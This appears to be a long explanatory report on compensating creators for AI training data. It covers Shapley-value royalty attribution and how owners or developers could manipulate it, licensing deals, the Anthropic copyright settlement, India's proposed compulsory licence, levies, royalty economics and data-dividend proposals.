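This applies the same surprisal measure to training data instead of prompts. A group's value is how much its works reduce the surprisal of the output.

For example, suppose one publisher's works remove 30 units, another's remove 10, and both together remove 36. The first publisher's Shapley value is (30 + 26) / 2 = 28 and the second's is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. They get 78% and 22% of the royalties.

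Someone still has to decide how much money goes into royalties. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another party and assuming that no model would exist without it. In the example, the developer would then get 52%, and the two publishers 38% and 10%. The developer's share is this large because the baseline assumes that nobody could replace it.

To test the rule, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on every combination of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. With four painters, there are only 16 combinations. The painter whose style an image imitated got the largest share. Tests with four brands' logos and with collections of text gave similarly sensible results. For example, when the output was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts got the highest value.

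These tests show that the rule can identify an obvious source, which is easier than dividing money correctly. The tests started from a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge collection of web images, which presumably included many Van Goghs. "Without Van Gogh" therefore meant only that some additional Van Goghs were left out of the later training.

Because shares always add up to 100%, the rule also pays owners when none of their work matters much. When the researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four owners had supplied, the four got nearly equal shares. The researchers see this as a sign that the rule avoids favouring anyone, but the four owners would still collect all the royalties for a Coca-Cola logo.

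### Owners who split themselves up

The Shapley Royalty Share treats each owner as one party, however much work that owner supplies. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that an owner can exploit this by dividing its works among several companies, a tactic they call a shell company attack.

Suppose two agencies each supply 100 equally useful photographs, and each extra photograph adds less value. The first 50 are worth $60, 100 are worth $80, 150 are worth $92 and all 200 are worth $100. If each supplier is paid the average of what it adds across every order in which the suppliers could join, each agency gets $50. If the second agency then splits into two companies with 50 photographs each, the first agency adds $80 when it joins first, $32 when it joins second and $20 when it joins last, so its payment falls to $44. The two new companies get $56 between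 them, although they supply no more photographs than the second agency did.

To fix this, Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each photograph and give each owner the total for its photographs. Each agency then gets $50, however the agencies organise themselves. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets versions of Shapley's usual conditions and keeps a group's value the same however the other works are grouped.

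They tried both rules on Stable Diffusion with 30 logo images each from Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone. Under the old rule, splitting Google's 30 images into sets of 20 and 10, and Sprite's likewise, raised their totals so much that both brands earned more than Vodafone when the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo. Under the new rule, the shares stayed about the same.

The new rule is harder to apply to text, because someone must decide what counts as one item. A photograph is an obvious unit, but a publisher could submit a book as one document or as 30 chapters. The rule also doesn't stop an owner from copying other people's most valuable works and claiming a share for the copies. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but say a general defence against both tricks is still an open problem.

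### Developers who lower the bill

Developers can manipulate attribution too, without changing the authors' data. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books, treating 15 as books whose authors are owed royalties and five as royalty-free. They then trained it further on the 15 and made it partly unlearn the five.

The authors' share of each royalty dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 cents under TRAK, and from 72 to 60 under LoGra, even though the model now relied more on their books. Texts that a model has partly forgotten have larger gradients than texts it has learned well, so these methods shifted credit to the forgotten books.

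After the change, a second model correctly identified the book each output most resembled 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the altered model's accuracy at predicting unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%. A company might not accept that loss to save on royalties. Further training on the authors' books alone did less damage, but it saved only 7 cents under TRAK.

People can also dispute which attribution method to use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that they could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A contract would therefore have to name the method in advance, and probably also say who runs it.

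### Is attribution accurate enough to set pay?

Music is well suited to testing attribution because a model can be trained on a few artists' complete catalogues. Deng and Ma (2024), in *Computational Copyright*, proposed attribution-based royalties for AI music. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then trained 22 more versions that each left one artist out. They could then compare the estimates of each artist's influence with the measured effect of leaving that artist out.

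Two attribution methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. For six of the 22 artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to rise when the artist's real contribution fell.

Noise in the scores matters because musicians generally prefer a steady income. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the best royalty rate is the informativeness of the score (0 for pure noise, 1 for perfect) divided by the artist's risk aversion. With perfect attribution and a risk aversion of 2, the rate would be 50%. For the median artist, it would be about 2%, with a fixed fee making up the rest. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and none of 100 artists did in a second experiment with written melodies and harmonies.

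This conclusion holds only if the goal is for pay to follow contribution. In the same model, a platform that cared only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, even with quite precise scores. The benchmark is also the leave-one-out test, so even a perfect measurement would make an artist whose style many others share look unimportant.

### Services that pay for sources

Sureel and Musical AI already sell attribution for music. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites ProRata, which combines attribution with AI search. The experiments above suggest that a musician should want such a company to disclose its method, who runs it, and how its scores compare with the effect of actually leaving a catalogue out of the training data.

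Attribution is easier when an AI looks up sources while answering, because the sources are on record and someone can rerun the answer without one of them to see what changes. *Parag Agrawal's AI startup wants to pay publishers* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the search company Parallel launched a service called Index in May 2026. Index pays publishers when AI agents use their work, but it doesn't pay for work used to train the model. Parallel bases payments on Shapley estimates of each source's contribution, and pays more for content that is unique, hard to replace or used in valuable work. Site owners can enter their web address to see which queries their content answers and how often agents use it.

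*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) offers one way to calculate such estimates for AI search. It breaks the value of an answer into parts, scores each part by its best source alone, and then divides the credit among the sources. If one source supports a point with a score of 1 and another with 0.6, the first gets 0.7 of the credit and the second 0.3. The method avoids trying every group of sources, and it used as little as a ninth of the computation that equally accurate earlier methods needed.

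#### Who would keep contributing?

Payments also affect who takes part. *Compensation Design*, by researchers at Google and two universities, analyses a platform that has a fixed budget and can see who contributes but not what it costs them. In its model, each contributor chooses whether to join. Adding contributors never reduces the total value, but each one adds less as others join.

If the platform divides its budget by Shapley value, there may be no stable set of participants, meaning one where nobody wants to join or leave. The proof uses four contributors, one of whom always wants to take part. Suppose the others are Ana, Ben and Dia, and only Ana is in at first. Ben joins, which pushes Ana's pay below her costs, so she leaves. Dia joins and Ben leaves. Ana comes back, Dia leaves, and the cycle starts again. This can happen however small the costs are compared with the budget.

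The alternative is to pay each contributor a share of the budget equal to its marginal contribution divided by the total value. A stable pattern always exists as long as every contributor's cost is below the budget. Let λ be the largest single cost as a fraction of the budget. The stable pattern's value is at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best the platform could have achieved with the same budget if it had known everyone's costs. This guarantee is 49.7% if no cost exceeds 1% of the budget, and it drops to a third if one contributor's cost is half the budget. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

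Shapley payments work better than the cycle suggests. If contributors learn from experience which choice earns them more, the platform still gets at least about half of the best possible value on average when costs are small. But paying by marginal contribution gives two identical sources nothing until one of them leaves.

These results apply to a publisher deciding whether to keep supplying new articles, but less well to training data, because a novelist whose books were used to train the model has already written them and can't opt out of a finished training run.

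### Should payment follow influence?

Even perfect attribution would not settle whether people should be paid when their work influences an output. Wang, Mittal and colleagues think they should, even when the output doesn't resemble the original. The developer does benefit from such works, but human writers also learn from books without paying a royalty on everything they write afterwards. And an article about a musician may help a model write stories about musicians mainly because it contains facts that nobody owns.

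Influence can also be negative. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 16% of the training texts made the model worse at predicting the test texts. Nobody would charge the people who wrote those texts, but if their scores are set to zero, the remaining scores add up to more than the total improvement.

More seriously, the Shapley Royalty Share, like the surprisal score for prompts, ignores how much each passage matters to the client. If a company owns thousands of dull business reports, they might remove more surprisal from the consultant's report than anyone else's work, while the source of the key market figure would earn very little. One could weight the important passages more heavily, but somebody would have to choose the weights. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) says more generally that researchers haven't agreed on a fair measure of influence or on how to turn it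 into money.

Some complaints have little to do with influence on a particular output. Illustrators may object that they never agreed to the training, or that they lost income because commissions went to AI. Those with the most common style may lose the most work and have the least measurable influence, because so many others draw the same way.

The sums per output are also tiny. In the earlier example, using the AI for the report cost $5. If the developer passed on half of that, a source with 1% of the influence would get 2.5 cents, probably less than it would cost to work out the share. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest calculating shares for a random sample of outputs and applying the average to all the income. That would make the cost manageable, but people would then be paid from the report's income according to their average influence, even if they had no influence on the report itself.

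## What have royalty and licensing schemes paid, and to whom?

Most of the money AI companies have paid writers and artists so far has come from contracts and lawsuits, and it hasn't depended on how much anyone's work influenced an output. The largest payment gives the same amount for every book.

Payment schemes differ in who has to agree and in what triggers the payment:

| Arrangement | Who must agree | What triggers payment | Example |
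|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The owner and the AI company | A contract for particular works | HarperCollins's books |
| Collective licence | A body acting for many owners, and the AI company | A contract for everything the body represents | Stim's music licence |
| Compulsory licence | Nobody, because the law gives permission | Use of the works, at a set rate | India's proposal |
| Levy | Nobody | Sale of a product or service, whichever works it used | The US levy on digital audio recorders |
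| Court settlement | Both sides, and a judge if it covers a whole class of owners | A claim that the company broke the law | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |

### Individual and collective licences

In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal with an AI company, reportedly Microsoft. The company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, and the author and publisher would split the money equally. Authors could refuse.

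News licences usually cover a whole archive. The Wall Street Journal valued its owner's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Staff journalists generally don't own their articles, so copyright doesn't entitle them to a share of that money or those credits. In music, Universal settled its lawsuit against the AI company Udio in 2025 and licensed recordings for a new service, but the companies didn't publish the price.

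A collecting society licenses many musicians' work and divides the income among them, so an AI company can avoid thousands of separate negotiations. Stim, the Swedish society, launched an AI licence in September 2025 that uses Sureel's attribution technology. GEMA, its German counterpart, has proposed a rate of 30% of an AI service's net income. That rate would yield at most $1.50 from the $5 spent on AI for the $1,000 report.

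The photo agency Shutterstock licenses its contributors' pictures to AI developers and pays part of the income into a fund. According to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, the fund divides the money by how much each person contributed. This takes little computation, but it rewards people for uploading more pictures, including AI-generated ones if the agency can't detect them.

The fees a collecting society can charge depend on what happens to companies that don't pay. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a case brought by GEMA that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The ruling was open to appeal. That month, a London court rejected the photo agency Getty's argument that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty had already dropped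 its claim about the model's training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain.

### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled the next year that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (AP, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small.

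The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, regardless of length, sales or effect on the model. By July, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The amount makes more sense as the price of avoiding a trial than as the value of a book to Claude. US law sets damages for most registered works at $750 to $30,000 each, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

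According to the official settlement site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, of about 70%, were planned for the week of 23 November 2026, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's final deposit. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 books. Self-published authors who own all their rights keep the full amount. For a traditionally published book, the author gets half by default, or about $1,102. If the owners of a book disagree about the split, payment moves to a later round, and a court-appointed official can decide.

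Many copyright owners got nothing from the Anthropic settlement. The plaintiffs accused the company of downloading more than seven million books. Some were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded any book that wasn't registered with the US Copyright Office in time.

The payment was for piracy, so it doesn't establish a royalty for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought and scanned the same books would have owed their authors nothing more. AI companies have a strong reason to buy their copies, but buying a book costs far less than $3,000.

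### India's proposed compulsory licence

US law has had a compulsory licence for music since 1909. It lets anyone record a song that its owner has already released on record, for a set fee that began at 2 cents a copy.

India's government proposed a similar scheme for AI in December 2025. It would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners couldn't refuse. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a developer would owe nothing until it commercialised its model, and would then pay a fixed percentage of its global revenue to a new central body. A government-run committee would set the percentage and review it every three years.

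The central body would pass the money to organisations that each represent one kind of work, such as music or books. Those organisations would pay the owners under their own rules. Owners would have to register their works to get paid, as Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) notes.

The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* points out that Indian copyright law applies only in India, so a company could train its model elsewhere, sell it to Indians and arguably owe nothing. The licence would also cover past training, but the lawful-access requirement would apply only from now on. A company that had trained on pirated books could therefore end up with a valid licence for them. Under the American settlement, by contrast, Anthropic had to pay only for the piracy.

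The Centre also expects the money to be spread so thinly among millions of creators that it wouldn't encourage anyone to create more. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) doubts that the money would reach them at all, and points to an Indian labour welfare fund that had collected 52 billion rupees without paying the money out. The advisory would rather have a market set the price than a single official body.

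The plan has stalled. The committee was due to produce a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction against OpenAI. In an interim order in July 2026, the court found that an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and ChatGPT's users. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court also held that developing language models would be economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. That is a good argument against thousands of separate contracts, but a much weaker one against a single compulsory licence, which would remove the need for them.

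### Levies

Levies on AI companies are mostly still proposals, but the United States has charged one on digital audio recorders since 1992. Makers and importers pay 2% of the wholesale price, whether or not the buyer copies any music. Congress also wrote the division into the law. Of every $100:

- record companies get $38.40;
- featured artists get $25.60;
- songwriters and music publishers get $16.67 each;
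- session musicians and backing singers get $2.67.

A levy doesn't require anyone to prove what was copied, but somebody still has to define which products it covers. This one raised little because it didn't cover computers, and in 1999 a court ruled that it didn't cover an early MP3 player either. An AI levy would face the same problem whenever a company added AI to a search engine or a word processor.

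### How high should a royalty be?

In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) argues that a royalty should pay for new works rather than old ones. Peukert reasons that paying for old works can't produce more of them, because they already exist, and that AI trained only on old works becomes less useful.

In Peukert's model, the value of AI depends on the stock of works, how much of that stock developers may use, and how fresh the stock is. Suppose there are 1,000 works and they lose a tenth of their informational value each year. Keeping the stock fresh then takes 100 new works a year. If creators make only 80, the freshness ratio is 0.8, and AI's value is multiplied by 0.8 to the power *m*, where *m* measures how much freshness matters. With *m* = 1, AI loses 20% of its value, and with *m* = 0.5, it loses about 11%.

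Under a royalty scheme, AI companies pay a share *r* of their sales *S* into a pool. A share *τ* of the pool covers administration, and creators get the rest, (1 − *τ*) × *r* × *S*. A higher rate doesn't always make the pool bigger, because AI companies pass the cost on to customers, some of whom stop buying.

The best royalty rate therefore depends on whose interests count. AI companies do best in the short run with a rate of zero, while creators do best with a high rate, though not the highest possible. For society, the best rate is usually the lowest one that keeps enough new works coming. That rate can be close to zero if administration is expensive or AI companies face little competition.

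Peukert illustrates this with made-to-scale figures, which he says are not policy advice. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year:

| Policy | Users' gain | AI companies' profit | Creators' net gain | Administration | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compulsory licence at the best rate for society | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Negotiated licences with equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |

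Free use with no payment gives a total of $79.8 billion. Adding a right to opt out lowers the total to $73.9 billion, because it removes some works from the training data and still provides no money for new ones. The opt-out option resembles current EU law on commercial text mining, and the British government favoured a similar rule when it consulted in December 2024.

Under the compulsory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion, but nearly all of it covers the cost of making the extra works, which leaves $3 million for all of them together. Negotiation would leave them with about $32 billion, so creators can accept the model and still have reason to reject its "best" policy.

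The best royalty in this example is about 49% of sales, though Peukert calls it "modest". That rate follows from the model's formulas, given royalties of $2.2 billion and profits of $2.3 billion. The royalty does little harm to users only because the example assumes fierce competition, which keeps the price of AI before the royalty close to 1% of what the keenest user would pay. The royalty roughly doubles that price, to about 2%. With less competition, the same rate would cost users much more. Administration takes about 11% of the royalties.

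The evidence that creators need the money comes from stock photo sites, where several studies found that contributions fell by about a fifth after changes involving AI. As Peukert acknowledges, none of the studies shows why. On Unsplash, the drop followed the release of images for commercial AI use, but contributors already let people use their pictures for free. They may have objected to the AI use itself, in which case a royalty wouldn't necessarily bring them back. Another study covered a site that began accepting AI-generated images, so its contributors may have left because of the competition.

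Peukert advises regulators to err on the high side, because a rate that is too low directly reduces the number of new works and so does more damage than one that is slightly too high. In a second study for the Parliament, Nicola Lucchi also recommends a legal right to payment, and adds that creators should not be able to sign it away.

### When can people negotiate?

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, separates cases where an AI company can identify the works it needs from cases where it can't. A chatbot about one television series, for example, clearly depends on that series, so the developer and the series' owner can agree on a price before training starts. In Gans's model, copyright makes society better off in such cases because the prospect of a good deal encourages creators to produce better work.

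A general model learns from so many works that nobody can negotiate over each one or know in advance which owners it will harm. Gans finds that, in this case, no copyright is better than full copyright if the works reduce the cost of training a good AI by a lot compared with the sales their owners can expect to lose.

Gans prefers a third rule. Developers could train on everything, and owners could later claim their lost profits if these exceeded a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $1,000, and two books would each have earned $10,000. If the AI reproduces enough of the first book to reduce its income by 2%, the author loses $200 and can't claim. If the AI reduces the second book's income by 40%, the author can claim $4,000. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, pays about $3,000 for each book.

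This rule keeps the training data complete and pays the people who lose most, but the developer must be able to afford the claims. It may also pay very little, because extracting a work from a model can cost more than buying it. Peukert estimates that extracting the first *Harry Potter* book from a language model would cost about $30, while a used copy costs less than $2. Gans also counts only sales lost because the AI reproduces a person's own work, so an illustrator who loses commissions to an AI that doesn't reproduce their work would have no claim.

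Licences for AI search avoid most of the difficulty because the sources are on record. Archive deals do too, because a single company owns thousands of articles. Negotiating a licence with a blogger who has twenty posts probably isn't worth the legal work.

### Paying creators without detecting AI

Any fund for human work has to avoid paying for AI-generated work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* proposes a way for a content platform to encourage human work without detecting AI. In its model, creators can make something by hand at a cost, generate something with AI for free, or do nothing. People who work by hand choose what kind of content to make, but AI output is a random draw, so AI produces a lot of some kinds of content and little of others.

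For example, suppose a video in a crowded category earns $25, one in a neglected category earns $100, and making a video by hand costs $80. AI produces a video in the neglected category only 10% of the time, so an AI video earns $32.50 on average. Making one for that category by hand leaves a profit of $20, so the creator uses AI. If the platform adds a $20 bonus for every video in the neglected category, including those made with AI, the profit from working by hand rises to $40 and the average AI video earns $34.50, so the creator works by hand.

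The example works only while the AI is hard to steer. If creators could ask AI for the neglected kind of video, they would earn $120 at no cost by using it, and the bonus would attract more AI videos. The model treats people who put effort into directing AI as a separate case, but current AI systems follow detailed instructions well enough that most users may soon fit that case. The bonus also rewards new videos that viewers want, so it doesn't compensate anyone for past training.

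### Dividing $100 million among a million works

Suppose AI companies pay $100 million into a pool for one million works. Of these, 10,000 are popular, 90,000 are specialised works with information that is hard to find elsewhere, and 900,000 are neither. Administration costs 10% of the pool, or 20% if somebody has to estimate each work's influence on the model.

Assume the popular works get 60% of all use and the specialised ones 10%, but that their shares of influence are 30% and 40%. The remaining works have 30% of both. Each work then earns:

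| Kind of work | Equal division | By use | By estimated influence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Popular | $90 | $5,400 | $2,400 |
| Specialised | $90 | $100 | $356 |
| Other | $90 | $30 | $27 |
| Total paid out | $90 million | $90 million | $80 million |

Equal division is best for the owners of the 900,000 ordinary works and for anyone who can produce works cheaply. If people registered another million machine-written texts, the payment per work would fall from $90 to $45.

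Dividing royalties by use favors the owners of popular works. Collecting societies can do this for music by counting plays, but a model may train on every book in its data the same number of times. A society would probably have to count sales or online searches instead, which measure how popular a book is with people rather than how useful it is to an AI.

Division by influence is best for the specialised works, if the estimates are right. But it costs $10 million more to run here than division by use, so the ordinary works receive slightly less, even though their share is 30% under both methods.

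Finding the owners costs money too. Peukert cites an estimate that about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU have owners whom nobody can identify or find. If the same were true of this pool, equal division would leave $11.7 million unclaimed. The scheme would need a rule on whether that money goes to the other owners, funds new work or returns to the AI companies.

### Is payment owed?

The simplest argument for payment is that AI companies earn money from other people's works, often without asking. The usual reply compares AI with human readers. Gans gives the example of somebody who buys business books, reads them and sells summaries, which copyright normally allows. But a person can read and summarise only so many books. A rule that did little harm to authors when readers were human may do a lot when one system can summarise every book for everyone.

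AI companies argue that training is lawful and therefore needs no payment. Alsup's decision supports them, though US law isn't settled. In the same week, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but suggested that training without permission would often be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing works. Even if training is lawful, a legislature can require payment for it, as India proposes to do. OpenAI adds that any single source is a tiny part of what a model learns. This is a good reason to pay each source very little, but it doesn't show that the sources together are owed nothing.

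Others object that royalties mostly enrich large rights holders. Peukert cites research suggesting that publishers and other intermediaries get most of the benefit of copyright, while all but the top few artists receive little. The licences so far partly support this, since the largest have gone to companies with big archives. But the split depends on the rules. The audio levy fixes the performers' share by law, and the Anthropic settlement normally gives authors half. A legislature could go further and have creators paid directly, although a publisher with more bargaining power might then offset this with smaller advances.

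## Would a data dividend pay people for their part in AI?

A data dividend would pay the public, or everyone who supplied data, from the income earned with AI. Royalties mainly suit people with a book, a song catalogue or a news archive to license. Most of the people whose writing trained AI models have only years of product reviews, forum answers and comments, and a dividend would include them too.

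### Data as labour

In the late 1990s, several computer scientists designed systems for paying tiny amounts, or micropayments, for material on the internet. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier extended the idea to ordinary users in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, arguing that people should earn money from their posts and other contributions online. Lanier and Weyl later described such payments as a possible source of income and meaning if robots replace many traditional jobs.

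Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl (2018), argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies treat data as capital they created by watching users, even though the users did part of the work. Because a few companies dominate data collection, they gain from getting the data free. The paper suggests competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" as a counterweight to these companies.

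A union for data suppliers could have far more bargaining power than its members have separately. Suppose a website has a million users, and a developer needs data from any 600,000 of them to train a model. If one user leaves, the developer can still train the model, so each user's marginal contribution is zero. If 500,000 leave together, the developer can't train it at all, so a union of that size could demand a share of the model's whole value. But a union can only withhold new data, not what existing models have already learned.

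California's governor proposed a statewide data dividend in a 2019 speech. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the choices involved in designing such a scheme. One of the main choices is whether to pay people according to how much their own data improved an AI or to pay everyone the same.

Equal payment can still be payment for a contribution. If nobody can tell a million forum users' contributions apart, the Shapley value also gives them equal shares. But this justifies paying only people who contributed. Someone who never went online could claim a share only on another ground, such as need or common ownership. Paying for contributions would also give a forum user in Kenya as good a claim as one in the United States.

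### What a 10% levy would pay

The writer Benjamin Todd wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 billion by July. A 10% levy on that revenue would raise $10 billion a year, enough to pay about $29 to each US resident or $1.20 to each person in the world.

These figures ignore administration costs and any sales lost because of the levy:

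| Source of the money | Raised per year | Per US resident | Per person worldwide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% of the two companies' revenue | $10 billion | $29 | $1.20 |
| The same after revenue doubles three times | $80 billion | $233 | $9.60 |
| All of the two companies' present revenue | $100 billion | $292 | $12 |
| 1% of US output, at about $30 trillion | $300 billion | $875 | $36 |

Revenue would have to reach about $3.4 trillion for a 10% levy to pay every American $1,000. If revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level just over five years after July 2026.

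Lawmakers could also extend the tax to cloud companies and chip makers. But AI developers are among those companies' customers, so this would tax some of the same money twice. A tax on the whole economy's output would avoid singling out AI, but most of the revenue would have nothing to do with anyone's data.

A practical reason to tax revenue instead of profit is that unprofitable AI companies would still have to pay. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They might pass a revenue levy on to customers, though. On the $5 of AI used for the $1,000 report, the levy would be 50 cents. If competition already keeps prices close to costs, customers would probably pay most of that, and heavy users of AI would fund everyone else's dividend.

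### What is one person's data worth?

There seems to be no good dollar estimate of what one person's data adds to a large language model. The table gives a rough ceiling on the average. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic gave all their revenue to Americans, each person would get $292 a year. One more person's data is probably worth much closer to zero, because millions of others have written similar things.

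Vincent and colleagues simulated how dividends would vary between people. They trained fairly simple models to sort things into categories, using ten datasets that included product reviews, medical records and people's incomes. They then estimated how much each model's errors would change if one training example were missing.

Some examples made the models worse, so the researchers needed a rule for turning negative scores into payments. They tried four. Suppose four people share $100, and their effects on a model are +4, +1, −1 and −4:

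| Effect on the model | Shift | Clipping | Absolute value | Binning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +4 | $50 | $80 | $50 | $33 |
| +1 | $31 | $20 | $0 | $33 |
| −1 | $19 | $0 | $0 | $17 |
| −4 | $0 | $0 | $50 | $17 |

Shifting raises every score by the same amount until the lowest is zero, then pays in proportion to the new scores. Clipping pays nothing for harmful data. The absolute-value rule ignores whether a score is positive or negative, on the theory that harmful examples can help developers find faults, and then shifts the lowest result to zero. Binning pays each person in the upper half twice as much as each person in the lower half.

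The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. For comparison, the index for US incomes was 39.1. When each person supplied one example, shifting made payments nearly equal, while clipping and taking absolute values sometimes raised the index to around 80. In one dataset, a small group earned 25 to 50 times the average.

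The near-equality under shifting is weak evidence of what people deserve, because a single very harmful contribution can produce it. If most scores lie between −1 and +1 but one person scores −100, shifting gives nearly everybody between 99 and 101 units.

Results differed for Amazon and Yelp reviews because some people had written many more than others. Even with shifting, payments were very unequal, almost the same as under a fixed fee per review. But when the researchers added up the effects of each person's reviews before shifting, the Gini index was never above 1.6. A prolific reviewer could therefore earn a lot or about the same as everyone else, depending on whether the effects are added up before or after shifting.

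The rules also produced pay gaps between groups. Under the absolute-value rule, the median man in the income dataset got 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a credit dataset, people under 40 got 1.5 times as much as older people. Many of the data examples described the contributors themselves, so they couldn't have earned more by working harder, only by lying about who they were.

These experiments are old and didn't involve language models, so they can't predict what a dividend from ChatGPT would look like. The estimates were also much less reliable for the one neural network, where their correlation with the measured effects was only 0.24, compared with 0.93 for the simplest kind of model. The simulations do show that the payment rule can matter more than the data, which is a good reason to pay everyone equally unless somebody can defend a particular rule.

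### Public funds and taxes on AI use

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly skip individual measurement. They differ in why the public should get the money.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 comes closest to claiming that people earned a data dividend. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders argues that AI rests on the "collective knowledge of humanity" and that the public should share in wealth from a public resource. Because the payments would go only to people in America, humanity's contribution explains why the companies should pay but not who receives the money, which has to be explained by common ownership.

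The fund would aim to pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 per person. If other shareholders received the same dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the fund would also own part of other companies' AI businesses. At first, the fund would probably have to sell shares to make these payments, which would reduce the public's stake.

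OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller stake, 5% of each leading AI company, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about a Financial Times report. At Sanders's valuations, a 5% stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100. The post calls the offer either hype or far too little to cover the damage.

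OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. This is closer to common ownership than to pay for data. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to handing over shares. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend propose a tax instead, which they call the best way to make the public a "co-owner of AI".

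Anthropic's proposals are based mainly on need. Anthropic (2026) organises policies by how high unemployment rises. It recommends giving people investment accounts now, which could hold shares in AI companies. It considers levies on AI use, "digital dividends" or public wealth funds only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and it doesn't yet advocate any of them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly suggests a basic income if job losses are large and permanent, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. Payments that depend on unemployment can't be payments for data, since losing a job doesn't increase what somebody contributed to a model.

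A US bill announced in September 2026 would tax the tokens that AI models process. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the money would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care rather than cheques. The bill is also a response to need, in this case possible mass unemployment.

Supporters like token taxes because they apply where customers use AI. *Token Taxes* points out that a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad. But tokens are a poor measure of value. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and double the price of one that costs $1. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price would avoid this disparity.

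The best thing to tax may also change over time. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour studying token taxes while humans are still the main consumers, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). If AI systems used much of the economy's resources, taxing computing hardware might work better, though it would discourage investment.

### Is Alaska a good model?

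Sanders's office and the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* both point to the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since the late 1970s, Alaska has put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund. Since 1982, it has used the earnings to pay residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend, whether or not they helped to produce any oil.

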